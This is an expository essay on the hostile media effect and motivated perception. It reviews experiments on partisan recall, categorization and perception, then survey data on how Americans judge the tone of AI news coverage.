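*The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* describes two other proposed mechanisms. In *selective recall*, partisans remember more of the content unfavorable to their side, perhaps because it stands out. In *selective categorization*, both sides remember the same passages but classify them differently, so a sentence that one side considers neutral or favorable to its opponents may seem like an attack to those opponents.

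Selective categorization draws on social judgment theory, a 1960s account of persuasion. According to the theory, people accept a range of positions, reject another range, and are indifferent to some in between. Strong involvement in an issue widens the range they reject, so a committed partisan objects to statements that a moderate would not object to.

The three mechanisms lead to different predictions when experimenters ask opposing partisans to carry out three tasks:

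| Mechanism | List what you remember | Classify these passages | Judge whether they belong in a fair report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective recall | Each side lists more that hurts it | The sides agree | The sides agree |
| Selective categorization | The sides list the same passages | Each side labels more of them as hostile | The sides agree about passages they label alike |
| Different standards | The sides list the same passages | The sides agree | Each side objects to passages that help the other |

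In practice a reader could do all three, and one can look like another. A person who says that most of a program was unfavorable could be relying on memory or on classification, so the percentages in the Beirut experiment could not separate the two.

### The tests on genetically modified food

Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart tried to separate the mechanisms in a 2004 companion to Gunther and Schmitt's experiment. Supporters and opponents of genetically modified food again read the same information, presented as either a newspaper article or a student's essay. The researchers then compared what partisans recalled from the text, how they classified its content, and whether they thought it was accurate.

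The essay made this a stricter test than comparing the two camps alone. Partisans might differ in many ways when they read about a subject they care about, not all of which would make them see bias. Since the hostility largely disappeared with the essay, its cause should have weakened too.

Only selective categorization could explain why partisans saw the text as hostile when it was presented as a news article but not when it was presented as an essay. They classified relatively more of the text as unfavorable to their side when they thought it was an article. They judged the article and the essay to be about equally inaccurate, so complaints about accuracy could not easily explain the difference. Selective recall did not explain it either.

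In 2006 Gunther and Liebhart repeated the tests in an experiment that varied the author and the size of the audience separately. Again, the data supported only the categorization mechanism. Partisans classified more of the same text as unfavorable when they thought many people would read it. The *Oxford Handbook* chapter connects this to social judgment theory, suggesting that partisans reject a wider range of statements when the audience is large. A sentence about crop yields might then seem harmless in coursework but seem like propaganda in a newspaper.

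However, a partisan may accept every sentence in an article as accurate and still think it left out the most important fact. Litovsky had participants read an article about a knife attack in Israel and asked them separately about eight possible flaws in it. They agreed most that it omitted relevant information (4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10), and less that it got facts wrong (3.3) or used poor language (3.0). Only 37 of the 102 participants declared a side in the conflict, so this is weak evidence about partisans, but it suggests that a test based on factual errors could miss the most common complaint.

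Litovsky also thought the ratings gave some support to selective recall, because they were lower when participants judged specific features with the article in front of them (average 3.1) than when they judged it as a whole without the text (4.6). But the questions also differed, and someone may be more willing to call an article unfair in general than to call its headline unfair, however well they remember it.

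### Evidence for categorization in the other direction

An earlier experiment found that partisans also classified content selectively, but they tended to see specific items as favorable to their own position, which should have made them happier with the news. In *The Causes of Hostile Media Judgments*, Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken (1994) showed television coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and of abortion to people on both sides of each issue. Partisans on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict still thought the coverage was biased against them. Partisans on abortion were much less consistent.

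These results are consistent if the viewers' standards were demanding enough. A viewer who classifies 60% of a program as favorable will still complain if they think a fair program would have been 80% favorable. The researchers found that viewers' earlier beliefs about media bias, together with their attitudes to the issue, accounted for their judgments of hostility, so some viewers may have been inclined to see bias before they watched the program.

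This is harder to reconcile with the experiments on genetically modified food, where partisans classified more of a news article as hostile. The studies used different issues and media, and the way they divided the material into items may also have mattered. Selective categorization has the best support in the direct tests that compared news with an essay, but it is too early to assume that partisans always classify passages as hostile to their own side.

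### Loyalty to a group

All three mechanisms describe what readers do with a text, but they don't explain why the same person would read it defensively on one occasion and calmly on another. Reid offered an answer in 2012 using self-categorization theory, which holds that people sometimes think of themselves as individuals and sometimes as members of a group. When they think as group members, they judge a message by whether it comes from their own group or a rival one, and by what it implies about each. On this view, explanations that start with the text and the reader's opinion of the issue leave out the reader's relationship to the source.

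Reid's experiments varied the apparent source of political messages. In these and similar studies, people saw identical items as more favorable to the left when they thought the source was left-wing, and more favorable to the right when they thought it was right-wing. The *Oxford Handbook* chapter lists Reid's work as support for selective categorization, which is about how readers sort passages. Despite the similar name, self-categorization is a different idea, about how readers sort themselves and other people into groups.

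Changing a message's source also does not cleanly test group loyalty. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2017), in *The Politics behind Perceptions of Political Bias*, point out that people without a side also judge messages by their source, although they have no group to defend. They may infer that a left-wing outlet probably meant to help the left. To show that loyalty matters, an experimenter would have to keep the source the same and change the situation of the reader's group.

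In a 2013 experiment by Hartmann and Tanis, all participants read the same article, but some had been told that their group had almost no public support and others that it had overwhelming support. Those told they had almost no support thought the article was biased against them, while the others thought it was neutral. In a 2012 experiment, Lee placed different user comments beside identical news stories. People who were highly involved in the issue saw much less hostile bias when the comments agreed with their politics, but other people did not. Lee attributed this mostly to fear of losing public support, so group loyalty and concern about the audience may be difficult to separate.

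These findings suggest that an article about AI could irritate readers more as their side loses influence. A researcher worried about catastrophe might tolerate a skeptical article while governments are listening to such worries, but find the same article hostile once they stop.

### Whether the explanations conflict

Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue that the main accounts conflict. Studies based on social judgment theory emphasize how far a message is from the reader's opinion, others the status of the reader's group, and still others how many people the message will reach. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan propose that all three matter because they affect how threatened partisans feel. In their model, people without a side ask which group a message favors, while partisans also ask whether it could hurt their own group.

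These accounts probably conflict less than they seem to, because one could describe the cause and the other what happens during reading. Low status or a large audience could make readers feel threatened, and they could then classify more passages as hostile.

Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan raise a more serious objection to the evidence for selective categorization. In the experiments available when they wrote, participants classified the content only after answering at least one question about whether the text was biased. Someone who has just called an article hostile might label its passages as hostile to justify that answer. The classification would then be a result of the judgment, though the researchers had treated it as the cause.

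Litovsky's study suggests that the order of questions can matter. Participants who first rated the article's overall bias later gave its specific features an average bias score of 3.9, compared with 3.1 for those who rated the features first. However, when each feature was considered separately, only the headline and the photograph scored significantly higher. The study therefore partly supports the objection, but it doesn't show that people reclassify an article's sentences to match their verdict. Experimenters could test this by having half of the partisans classify the passages before anyone mentions bias.

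The objection also affects the comparison between articles and essays. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue that an inaccuracy in a newspaper threatens partisans more than the same one in an essay. If so, equal accuracy ratings would not rule out different standards, because partisans might notice the same faults in both texts but call them bias only when they could influence the public.

In a 2012 study, Gunther and colleagues found that audience size made no difference when the message clearly favored the reader's side. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan also argue, less convincingly, that this finding is incompatible with selective categorization. A clearly favorable article contains few passages that its supporters could plausibly classify as hostile, so a larger audience would have little effect even if they categorized selectively.

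### Bad news that both sides understand

Sometimes both sides can see perfectly well whom a piece of news hurts. Perryman, Foley and Wagner (2020), in *Is Bad News Biased?*, tested whether voters would still hold the news against the report. In the week before the 2016 election, they gave people who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump a short article of about 250 words, made to look like a page from Reuters. The article reported a state poll in which Trump led by five points, Clinton led by five points, or the two were tied. Participants then rated how biased the article was against their preferred candidate, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very):

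| Poll result | Clinton voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| Own candidate ahead | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Tied | 1.04 | 1.16 |
| Own candidate behind | 1.56 | 1.76 |

Of the people who read that their candidate was behind, 69% saw at least some bias, compared with 44% of those who read that their candidate was ahead or tied. Supporters of the two candidates reacted similarly, and responses to the tied and winning versions differed less from each other than either did from responses to the losing version.

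The researchers had deliberately asked about "bias" rather than favorability. A poll with Clinton behind is unfavorable to her, so a question about favorability could have measured only whether voters had read the report accurately. The researchers concluded that many voters did not separate the information from the journalism that reported it.

The researchers also reported that average perceived bias was significantly above zero in both camps. That result is less informative because the scale had no answer for bias in favor of one's own candidate, so even a few people who saw hostility would raise the average above zero. Comparing responses to the different poll results avoids this problem, although the versions also named different states so that the numbers would match real polling.

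Selective categorization doesn't explain much here, since both camps presumably agreed that trailing in a poll was bad news. Different standards might explain more. The researchers raise the possibility that participants thought Reuters had chosen to report this poll and ignore better ones. They also suggest that some people now use "biased" to mean little more than "unflattering to my side". Follow-up questions would be needed to tell these explanations apart, because people who only mean "unflattering" may have no complaint about the journalism.

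### One sentence about a delayed model

In a hypothetical example, a newspaper reports, "The laboratory postponed its new model after safety tests showed that it could deceive users." Three people read the sentence: a developer who favors fast progress, a campaigner who fears catastrophe, and a critic mainly concerned with the harm AI already does.

Under selective categorization, all three remember the sentence correctly, but each classifies it as unhelpful to their own cause. The developer classifies it as alarm, because it presents AI as deceitful. The campaigner classifies it as reassurance, because the tests worked and the company acted responsibly. The critic classifies it as promotion, because a model too dangerous to release must be impressive.

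With selective recall, the two would disagree because they remembered different parts of the sentence. A week later, the developer might remember that the model deceived people and forget the delay, while the campaigner remembers that the laboratory caught the problem in time. If they read the sentence again, they would agree about what it said and how to classify it.

If the three disagreed because they held different standards, they would agree from the start that the newspaper had reported a safety problem and the company's response. The developer might complain that a fair article would have explained how artificial the tests were. The campaigner might want a paragraph on the deception that tests fail to detect, and the critic might think the space should have gone to people harmed by existing products.

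Group loyalty could change these reactions even if the wording stayed the same. The developer might accept the sentence on the laboratory's own website but call it scaremongering on a campaign group's page. If the developer reacted like the voters whose candidate was behind, the newspaper might seem biased to them just because the delay was bad news for the laboratory.

The experiments on genetically modified food measured whether partisans thought a passage helped or hurt their side. A complaint about how much coverage concerns AI risk also depends on whether readers think a passage is about risk at all. The campaigner who finds the sentence reassuring might leave it out of a mental count of risk coverage, or might count it because its subject is a dangerous model. To find out, experimenters could ask readers whether each passage concerns a danger from AI and, separately, whether it makes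 that danger seem larger or smaller. The developer and the campaigner might disagree only on the second question, in which case their opposite impressions of the article would not produce different estimates of how much of it concerns risk.

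## Experiments on whether wishes and loyalties change what people see

A partisan who labels a neutral passage as hostile may sincerely read it that way, or may know it is neutral and be making a point. The difference matters to an editor because clearer wording might satisfy only the sincere reader. Psychologists have studied this problem with simpler material than news, such as football fouls and drawings that look like either of two animals. They use the term *motivated perception* for cases where a person's wishes or group loyalty change what that person reports seeing. The definition covers only reports, and researchers still dispute whether sight itself changes.

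### A football game and a protest

In November 1951 Dartmouth played a rough football game at Princeton. Princeton's star player left in the second quarter with a broken nose, and people on the two campuses were soon blaming each other. For *They Saw a Game*, Hastorf and Cantril (1954) showed a film of the game to 48 Dartmouth students and 49 Princeton students and asked them to note every infraction. According to Rauner Library (2024), Dartmouth's archive, Dartmouth students saw about four infractions by each team, while Princeton students saw about four by their own team and nearly ten by Dartmouth.

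The two groups therefore agreed about Princeton's conduct but not Dartmouth's. It isn't obvious which side's loyalty distorted what it saw. Officials had penalized Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, which suggests that the Princeton students may have been at least partly right. One Dartmouth alumnus who watched a copy of the film couldn't see the infractions and insisted that someone had cut parts out.

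Hastorf and Cantril concluded that "the 'thing' simply is not the same for different people", so people do not hold different attitudes toward the same event. That conclusion is stronger than their data require. A foul is a judgment about rules and intentions, so two students could see the same collision and disagree about whether it broke the rules. Boon and Davies (1996), in *Extra-stimulus influences on eyewitness perception and recall*, described the finding as a link between loyalty and judgments of blame, although others had widely cited it as evidence of unwitting distortion.

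Hastorf and Cantril also couldn't assign students to colleges at random. In *'They Saw a Protest'*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) varied loyalty while keeping the video and the kind of viewer the same. About 200 American adults watched a video of a demonstration that police had broken up, and acted as jurors in a lawsuit against the police. Half believed the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed they were outside a military recruitment center, protesting against the rule that barred openly gay people from serving. The police said the demonstrators had blocked the entrance and threatened people, which the demonstrators denied.

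The researchers had measured each juror's cultural outlook, meaning how strongly the juror favored hierarchy over equality and individual freedom over the needs of the community. Jurors with opposite outlooks who thought the protest was for the same cause disagreed sharply about the facts, including whether the demonstrators had obstructed anyone. Jurors with the same outlook also disagreed sharply if they thought the protest was for different causes. A general fondness for order or for protest can't explain this second disagreement, since these jurors differed only in what the researchers had told them.

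It is still unclear whether the participants saw what they wanted to see. A juror might sincerely believe that demonstrators outside clinics tend to block doors, and might interpret a blurry scuffle based on that belief rather than on a wish. To show that wishes matter, an experimenter would have to give people a wish unrelated to what they already believe.

### Drawings with two readings

In *See What You Want to See*, Balcetis and Dunning (2006) told Cornell students that a computer would assign them either orange juice or a green, chunky, foul-smelling "veggie smoothie" to drink. For some students a letter meant juice and a number meant smoothie, and for others the reverse. The computer then showed, for 0.4 seconds, a figure that could be read as either a B or a 13, and appeared to crash. The experimenter, who had been busy with paperwork, asked whether anything had appeared on the screen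 before the crash.

Of the students who hoped for a letter, 72% said they had seen a B and none said 13. Of those who hoped for a number, 61% said 13 and 24% said B. The rest reported seeing nothing. These figures cover 63 of the 88 participants. The researchers had decided beforehand to exclude anyone who noticed that the figure was ambiguous, guessed the purpose or wanted the smoothie. Including the 15 who noticed the ambiguity made little difference.

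The other four experiments used a drawing that looks like either a horse's head or a seal:

| Experiment | Participants analyzed | Saw a horse when hoping for a farm animal | Saw a horse when hoping for a sea creature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points game, with candy or canned beans at stake | 43 | 67% | 27% |
| Same game, with a hidden camera recording eye movements | 79 | 84% | 58% |
| Same game, with a word-recognition task | about 166 | 97% | 76% |
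| Reward rule switched after viewing | 27 | 100% | 57% |

In all four experiments, hoping for a sea creature made people less likely to see the horse. But in three of them, most people who hoped for a sea creature still saw the horse, so the drawing itself also had a good deal of influence.

Students who wanted juice had a reason to lie, and Balcetis and Dunning tried to rule this out in several ways. In one, they showed 28 other students a plain B or a plain 13, and all 28 reported it correctly, even when that meant getting the smoothie. This is limited evidence of honesty in the original experiment, because a person who would never call a plain B a 13 might still slant a report of an uncertain glimpse.

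The eye movements are harder to fake. After the drawing disappeared, the screen showed a box for farm animals on one side and a box for sea creatures on the other. Among participants hoping for a farm animal, 63% looked first at the farm box and 14% at the sea box. Among those hoping for a sea creature, 31% looked first at the farm box and 42% at the sea box.

In the last experiment, after the drawing had vanished but before anyone had reported an animal, the experimenter pretended to have mixed up the rules, so the animal that had meant juice now meant smoothie. Anyone who had noticed both animals and wanted juice should have named the one that now earned it. Yet all 13 students who had first hoped for a farm animal said they had seen a horse, even though that got them the smoothie. This is the best evidence in the paper that people weren't lying, although only four people in the other group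 reported a seal, so a few different answers would have weakened the result considerably.

In the word-recognition experiment, after seeing the drawing, people recognized words such as "saddle" or "flipper" faster when the words matched the animal they hoped for, by 318 milliseconds for farm animals and 105 for sea creatures. They were already 73 to 85 milliseconds faster before they saw the drawing, which suggests that hoping for an animal had prepared them to find it. However, people's reaction times after seeing the drawing were unrelated to the animal they reported (r = .05), so the reaction times and the reports can't both be good measures of what each person saw.

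### A head start and a tilt

A wish could affect what people report seeing by making them readier to give the answer they want, or by changing how they take in the evidence. Leong and colleagues (2019) tried to measure these two effects separately in an experiment that rewarded honesty.

Thirty people lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures that blended a face with a landscape or building. They earned 10 cents each time they correctly said which was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate or opponent bet 40 cents on "face" or "scene". Participants gained 40 cents if a teammate's bet was right and lost 40 if it was wrong, and the reverse applied to an opponent's bet. Their answers had no effect on the bet, which depended only on the picture's actual composition, so the best strategy was to ignore the bets and answer accurately.

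The participants nevertheless leaned toward the answer they hoped was true. When the opponent bet on "face", they leaned away from that answer, so the effect was not just a result of reading the word a few seconds earlier. The more participants leaned, the less they tended to earn (r = −.49). Another 28 people who did the task outside a scanner behaved similarly.

The researchers analyzed the answers with a *drift diffusion model*, which treats a decision as a marker moving along a line between "face" and "scene". At each moment the person takes a noisy sample of the picture, which nudges the marker one way or the other. The person answers when the marker reaches either end. In symbols, the marker's position x changes by

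x(t + Δt) = x(t) + vΔt + noise

where v is the average direction and strength of the nudges. The marker starts at z, somewhere between 0 ("face") and a ("scene"). A person who hopes for a scene might start closer to that end, which is a head start. Or the nudges themselves might lean toward "scene", which is a tilt.

With a balanced picture and no tilt, the chance of answering "scene" is z/a, so a person whose marker starts 55% of the way along will give that answer 55% of the time. A small tilt from a central starting point could produce the same 55%. Response times distinguish the two, because a head start mostly affects quick answers, which are given before much evidence has built up, while a tilt affects quick and slow answers alike.

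Leong and colleagues compared four versions of the model using a score that rewards close fit and penalizes complexity, with lower scores being better. The version without bias scored 12,735. Adding a head start lowered the score to 12,619, adding a tilt instead lowered it to 12,546, and adding both lowered it only slightly further, to 12,535. The evidence is therefore stronger for the tilt than for the head start, whose estimated range just includes zero (−0.003 to 0.105).

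A tilt in the model doesn't prove that the picture looked different, because people would produce a similar pattern if they leaned further toward a preferred answer the longer they deliberated, so the researchers needed the brain scans. Activity in visual areas resembled the response to a scene slightly more when people wanted a scene, though only in the more biased half of the participants. This difference was related to each person's tilt, not to the head start. The head start was related to activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, and that activity rose before the picture appeared.

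*Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, a separate 2019 study, found both kinds of bias in a task more like reading the news. People used a series of clues to judge whether they were visiting a desirable or an undesirable factory. The head start was tiny, and the marker began 51.2% of the way toward "desirable", where 50% would be neutral.

### Whether this is really sight

Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), counted more than 175 papers published since 1995 that claimed to show that beliefs, desires or other mental states change what people see. They argued that none of the papers showed this, because other explanations could account for the results.

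People may change their judgment rather than their perception. In one experiment, people who threw a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who threw a light one. Other researchers later asked some participants how far away the target looked, and others how far away they felt it was, taking everything into account. The ball's weight affected only the second group's answers. Similarly, a Princeton student might see a collision just as a Dartmouth student does but judge it more harshly.

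People may also adjust their answers to suit the experimenter. Wearing a heavy backpack had seemed to make hills look steeper, but the effect vanished when researchers told participants that the backpack held monitoring equipment. A later experiment by Balcetis and Dunning has a related problem. Participants tried to throw a beanbag as close as possible to a gift card, and their throws fell short more often when the card was worth $25 than when it was worthless. Balcetis and Dunning inferred that the valuable card looked closer. Firestone and Scholl replied that people who really wanted to win might have aimed short in case the beanbag bounced.

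Memory is another possible explanation. People seem to recognize morally loaded words unusually easily, but this could be because each one reminds them of others, as would happen with any set of related words.

One of Firestone and Scholl's tests is named after the painter El Greco, whose elongated figures people once attributed to an eye defect that stretched everything he saw. Such a defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so the two distortions would have canceled out. Firestone and Scholl applied the same logic to a finding that people who had been thinking about an unethical act rated a room as darker. They asked people to match the room's brightness to a set of gray patches. If everything had looked darker, the patches would have too, and the effect should have disappeared. It didn't, so people must have been judging the room differently without seeing it differently.

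Balcetis and Dunning's ambiguous-figure experiments withstand criticism better than most of these studies, because the switched reward makes strategic answers unlikely. Attention could still explain the results, since someone hoping for a seal might look first at the part of the drawing that resembles flippers. Firestone and Scholl compare this to closing one's eyes, which changes what reaches the visual system but not how it works. Some commentators who replied to them thought that effects of attention do count against the idea that the visual system is sealed off from the rest of the mind. Leong and colleagues' scans partly answer the objection that people merely report what they want to see, but the researchers suspected that attention caused some of the change in the visual areas. A later review, *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*, argues that wishes bias perception and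 action through separate brain systems.

We don't have to settle most of this argument to understand disputes about AI coverage. Everyone agrees that AI's critics and enthusiasts see the same words on the page, and that deciding an article is alarmist is a judgment. Firestone and Scholl accept that wishes and circumstances influence judgments. Their point about strategic answers is a bigger problem, because people who complain about coverage have an audience and often a cause.

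### Paying people to be accurate

Surveys regularly find that Democrats and Republicans disagree about plain facts. In 1988, after unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan, more than 80% of strong Republicans but about 30% of strong Democrats said it had improved. If people hold these beliefs sincerely, they should give the same answers when they are paid for correct ones.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether party loyalty biases answers to factual questions, using national surveys of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. They asked about topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and offered some respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They measured bias as the percentage of wrong answers that reflected well on the respondent's party minus the percentage that reflected badly on it. Payment cut the bias by nearly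 half, from 11.5 percentage points to 6.1.

In the second survey, another group got no money but read a message asking them to answer as accurately as they could, because the researchers wanted to know whether official statistics were reaching the public. This worked about as well:

| 2008 survey | Answers that flattered the respondent's party | Answers that reflected badly on it | Bias (points) |
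|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 31.6% | 3.4 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 30.3% | 3.8 |

The incentives made the most difference to people who knew a lot about politics, who were also the most biased without them. The incentives appeared to work less well when the questions mentioned President Bush, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

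*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found larger reductions in the gap between the parties. Paying for correct answers cut the gap by more than half, and paying people a smaller amount to admit they didn't know cut it by about 80%. Many partisans apparently had no firm belief. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review, similarly emphasizes that respondents make up many of their answers on the spot.

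Money could have halved the gap by reducing lying, guessing or both. Some people may have known the right answer but given a wrong one to cheer for their party. Others may have guessed that things were bad because the other party was in power, then thought harder when money was at stake. Prior and colleagues' respondents typically spent 9 seconds on the introductory screen without incentives and 30 seconds when offered money, though the paid version also had longer instructions. In some later survey experiments, uninformed guessing appeared to account for more of the gap than cheering did.

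Wishes may not explain the remaining gap, either. Democrats and Republicans follow different news, and someone who sincerely believes a wrong figure will give it whatever the reward. Leong and colleagues' experiment provides clearer evidence that payment doesn't eliminate bias, since its participants all saw the same kind of pictures and lost money by being biased.

Complaints about AI coverage probably express a fair amount of loyalty to a side, not just belief. Jensen Huang, who put the share of doom in AI messaging at 90%, might well have named a lower figure if he had been paid for accuracy under an agreed codebook. But payment could correct only his estimate of the share, because there is no right answer to reward on how much coverage risk deserves.

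### Different expectations without any wish

People with no stake in the outcome can also read the same thing in opposite ways, if they start from different beliefs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. Suppose two students watch a collision in the Dartmouth game, and the likelihood ratio is 2. What they see is twice as probable if the collision was a deliberate foul than if it wasn't. A Princeton student who has read about Dartmouth's dirty play thinks beforehand that 60% of such collisions are deliberate. The student's odds rise from 1.5 to 3, a probability of 75%. A Dartmouth student who thinks only 20% are deliberate moves from odds of 0.25 to 0.5, a probability of 33%.

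Both students have treated the film the same way, and both now think a foul is more likely than before. But if each marks a foul when the probability is above one half, the Princeton student marks this one and the Dartmouth student doesn't. Over six similar collisions their counts would differ by six, roughly the gap Hastorf and Cantril found. The campus newspapers had given the two groups very different accounts of the game, so the students may well have started with such different beliefs.

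This could also explain the jurors' disagreement about the protest, and some of the biased assimilation of mixed research evidence. It doesn't explain Balcetis and Dunning's results. They randomly assigned which animal each student would hope for, and when nothing was at stake in the points game, 65% of one group and 70% of the other saw a horse. It also doesn't fit Leong and colleagues' experiment, where participants knew the bets carried no information about the picture. Wishes evidently have some effect of their own, at least with drinks and small sums of money. In the experiments on real loyalties, which matter more to people, nobody has separated what participants wanted from what they already believed.

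A lot of AI news is open to honest disagreement of this kind. When a company announces that its new model finds security flaws better than human experts can, a reader who thinks companies exaggerate will take it for advertising, and one who thinks the technology is dangerous will take it for a warning. Neither has to want their interpretation to be true. They go wrong only if they then treat their own classifications as new evidence. The first reader, for example, might label 50 ambiguous announcements "hype" on the assumption that companies exaggerate, then cite them as proof that companies produce little else.

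### When clear cases become rarer

Categories can also shift within one person. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots were blue. The researchers then reduced the proportion for some participants, eventually to 6%. As blue dots became rarer, these participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

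The same thing happened with more serious categories. When threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they started to reject innocuous ones. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to stay consistent prevented it. Loyalty is hard to use as an explanation, since people presumably had no stake in whether a dot was blue.

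If people treat "AI doom" in the same way, they might not notice when it declines. Suppose that one year, out of 100 articles, 30 clearly warn of catastrophe, 20 discuss safety testing or regulation, and 50 cover other topics. The next year, the clear warnings fall to 10, the articles on testing and regulation stay at 20, and the rest rise to 70. A reader who counts only clear warnings in both years sees the share of risk articles fall from 30% to 10%, but one who starts counting articles on testing and regulation in the second year still sees 30% and will sincerely report that nothing has changed. The amount of risk coverage could also hold steady while becoming milder, and a reader who finds it excessive might feel no relief. Someone who attends AI summits, where risk language has become less common, might find each one as gloomy as the last.

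This inference comes from experiments with dots, faces and research proposals, and no one appears to have tested it with AI news. Levari and colleagues' participants judged hundreds of items in quick succession, while newspaper readers see articles about AI over months, mixed with articles on many other subjects. Readers could also have good reasons to count more articles as being about risk, for example after learning that a dry article about testing concerns the same dangers as an alarming one.

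The effect would push everyone in the same direction if everyone read the same news. But an engineer who spends every day on forums about AI catastrophe sees so many clear warnings that a cautious newspaper article may hardly seem like one. An investor who reads mostly about products and share prices might see the same article as another warning. They would disagree about how to classify it because of what else they had read, even if neither wanted to find it alarming or reassuring.

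## Surveys of how people judge the tone of AI news

In an experiment, the researcher decides what people read. A pollster can ask about the AI news that people come across in ordinary life, and the polling company Ipsos has asked the same question about it three times in its Consumer Tracker, a regular online survey of American adults. Ipsos (2026) gives the results for the statement "Most coverage of AI I see in the news is favorable":

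| Poll | People interviewed | Agree | Agree strongly | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1,109 | 39% | 10% | 45% | 11% | 16% |
| June 2025 | 1,096 | 44% | 10% | 41% | 12% | 15% |
| June 2026 | 1,082 | 38% | 7% | 53% | 17% | 9% |

Ipsos's *AI has a PR problem with Americans* leads with the fall from 44% to 38% in the share who found the coverage mostly favorable. This is the less certain of the two changes since 2025. Ipsos puts the uncertainty in its 2026 figures at about 5 points either way, which implies about 7 points for the difference between two such polls. The 6-point fall is within that range, while the 12-point rise in disagreement is well outside it. These ranges depend on Ipsos's weighting, because the company recruits people from online panels rather than at random from the whole population.

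The share who agreed in 2026 was also almost the same as in 2023. Over those three years, "don't know" answers fell by 7 points and disagreement rose by 8. These figures are consistent with undecided people becoming critical, but the polls don't follow individuals, so they can't confirm it. People also had more coverage to judge, since in each poll nearly four in five (77%, 79% and 79%) said they were seeing more about AI than six months before.

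Ipsos suggests that the news became more negative because AI executives kept predicting that many jobs would disappear, and because people don't want data centers near their homes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, provides some support for the second reason. In its two surveys of about 1,300 Americans each, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed over the same period (42% and 39%). Neither survey included a question about whether the news had changed people's minds.

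Some of the change may also have come from the audience. Ipsos asked the same people whether they agreed that AI was portrayed favorably in movies and on television, and the share who disagreed rose from 36% to 45% between 2025 and 2026. People who had grown more negative about AI may have begun to notice unfavorable portrayals, or to remember them better. That is at least as likely as film studios turning against AI in the same year as newsrooms.

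### What the Ipsos question measures

The Ipsos statement that most AI coverage is favorable is about the tone of the coverage, not how much of it concerns risk. Someone who thinks the coverage is evenly balanced should disagree with the statement, so the 53% who disagreed in 2026 include an unknown number of people who found the news neutral or mixed.

Respondents can also disagree without complaining about the coverage. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may find the coverage unfavorable and be glad of it. In terms of the earlier model, the question measures something about the coverage people perceive but nothing about the coverage they think is warranted. The answers are therefore hard to compare with those from the Beirut experiment, in which Vallone and colleagues asked directly whether the programs were biased.

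### Republicans and Democrats

If people judge AI news by their own position on AI, groups with different positions should describe the news differently. Party is the easiest comparison to make because pollsters routinely break down their results by party. Ipsos' *People are split on whether news coverage of AI is favorable* (June 2025) reports no partisan split on AI coverage, although Republicans and Democrats had disagreed widely about coverage of the economy earlier that year.

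Ipsos' *Most Americans aren't seeing positive news about the economy* worded the question differently and got another answer, with 28% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats saying they were seeing positive news about AI. The release gives no date or sample size, but it appears among items from August 2025 on Ipsos' *Economy* page. Ipsos (2025) interviewed 1,085 adults in each wave from late July to late August. If about 350 of them belonged to each party, the 10-point gap would be uncertain by around 8 points either way, so it is probably real but could be quite small.

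Both results can be right. In the second question people could apparently describe the news as positive, negative or neutral, while in June they had to say whether most of it was favorable. A Republican who saw a few positive stories among many neutral ones might call AI news positive and still disagree that most of it was favorable.

Republicans also reported seeing more positive news than Democrats on some other subjects. On the economy, 26% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats reported positive news, and on weather and climate, 24% and 9% did. On crime, about 10% of each party did. With a Republican in the White House, Republicans may have felt better about the news in general, or may have followed outlets with more positive coverage. The AI gap was smaller than the gaps on the economy and on weather and climate, so it may have had little to do with AI.

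### Setting the reports beside attitudes to AI

Republicans are also somewhat more optimistic about AI than Democrats. In Annenberg's February and March survey, 21% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 10 years. In June and July, the figures were 22% and 15%.

The group that was more favorable to AI therefore also reported more favorable news about it. A hostile media effect would predict the reverse, since people who like AI should be quicker to see the coverage as hostile. People seem instead to have seen their own opinion in the news, as partisans in Gunther and Schmitt's study sometimes saw theirs in a text they thought was a student's essay.

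The evidence is weak, though. Ipsos and Annenberg interviewed different people about half a year apart. Republicans and Democrats also follow different outlets, which cover AI differently, so both groups could be accurately describing what they saw. A Republican who reports positive AI news may still think it should be more positive, which neither survey would have detected.

Party is also a very poor stand-in for a position on AI, and a short calculation shows how poor. Call people who expect a positive impact optimists, and suppose that optimists in both parties react to the news in the same way, as do the others. The party gap that comes from attitudes to AI is then

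party gap = (optimists among Republicans − optimists among Democrats) × d

where d is how much more likely an optimist is than anyone else to report positive news. With Annenberg's figures of 21% and 13%, the first factor is 0.08. A strong hostile media effect might make optimists 30 points less likely to report positive news, so that d = −30. That would move the party gap by only −2.4 points, which a survey of this size couldn't detect. Even if every optimist reported positive news and nobody else did, the gap would be 8 points, less than the 10 that Ipsos found. On these assumptions, optimism about AI can't account for the whole gap, and it probably accounts for very little. The comparison could easily hide a hostile media effect among people who do care about AI.

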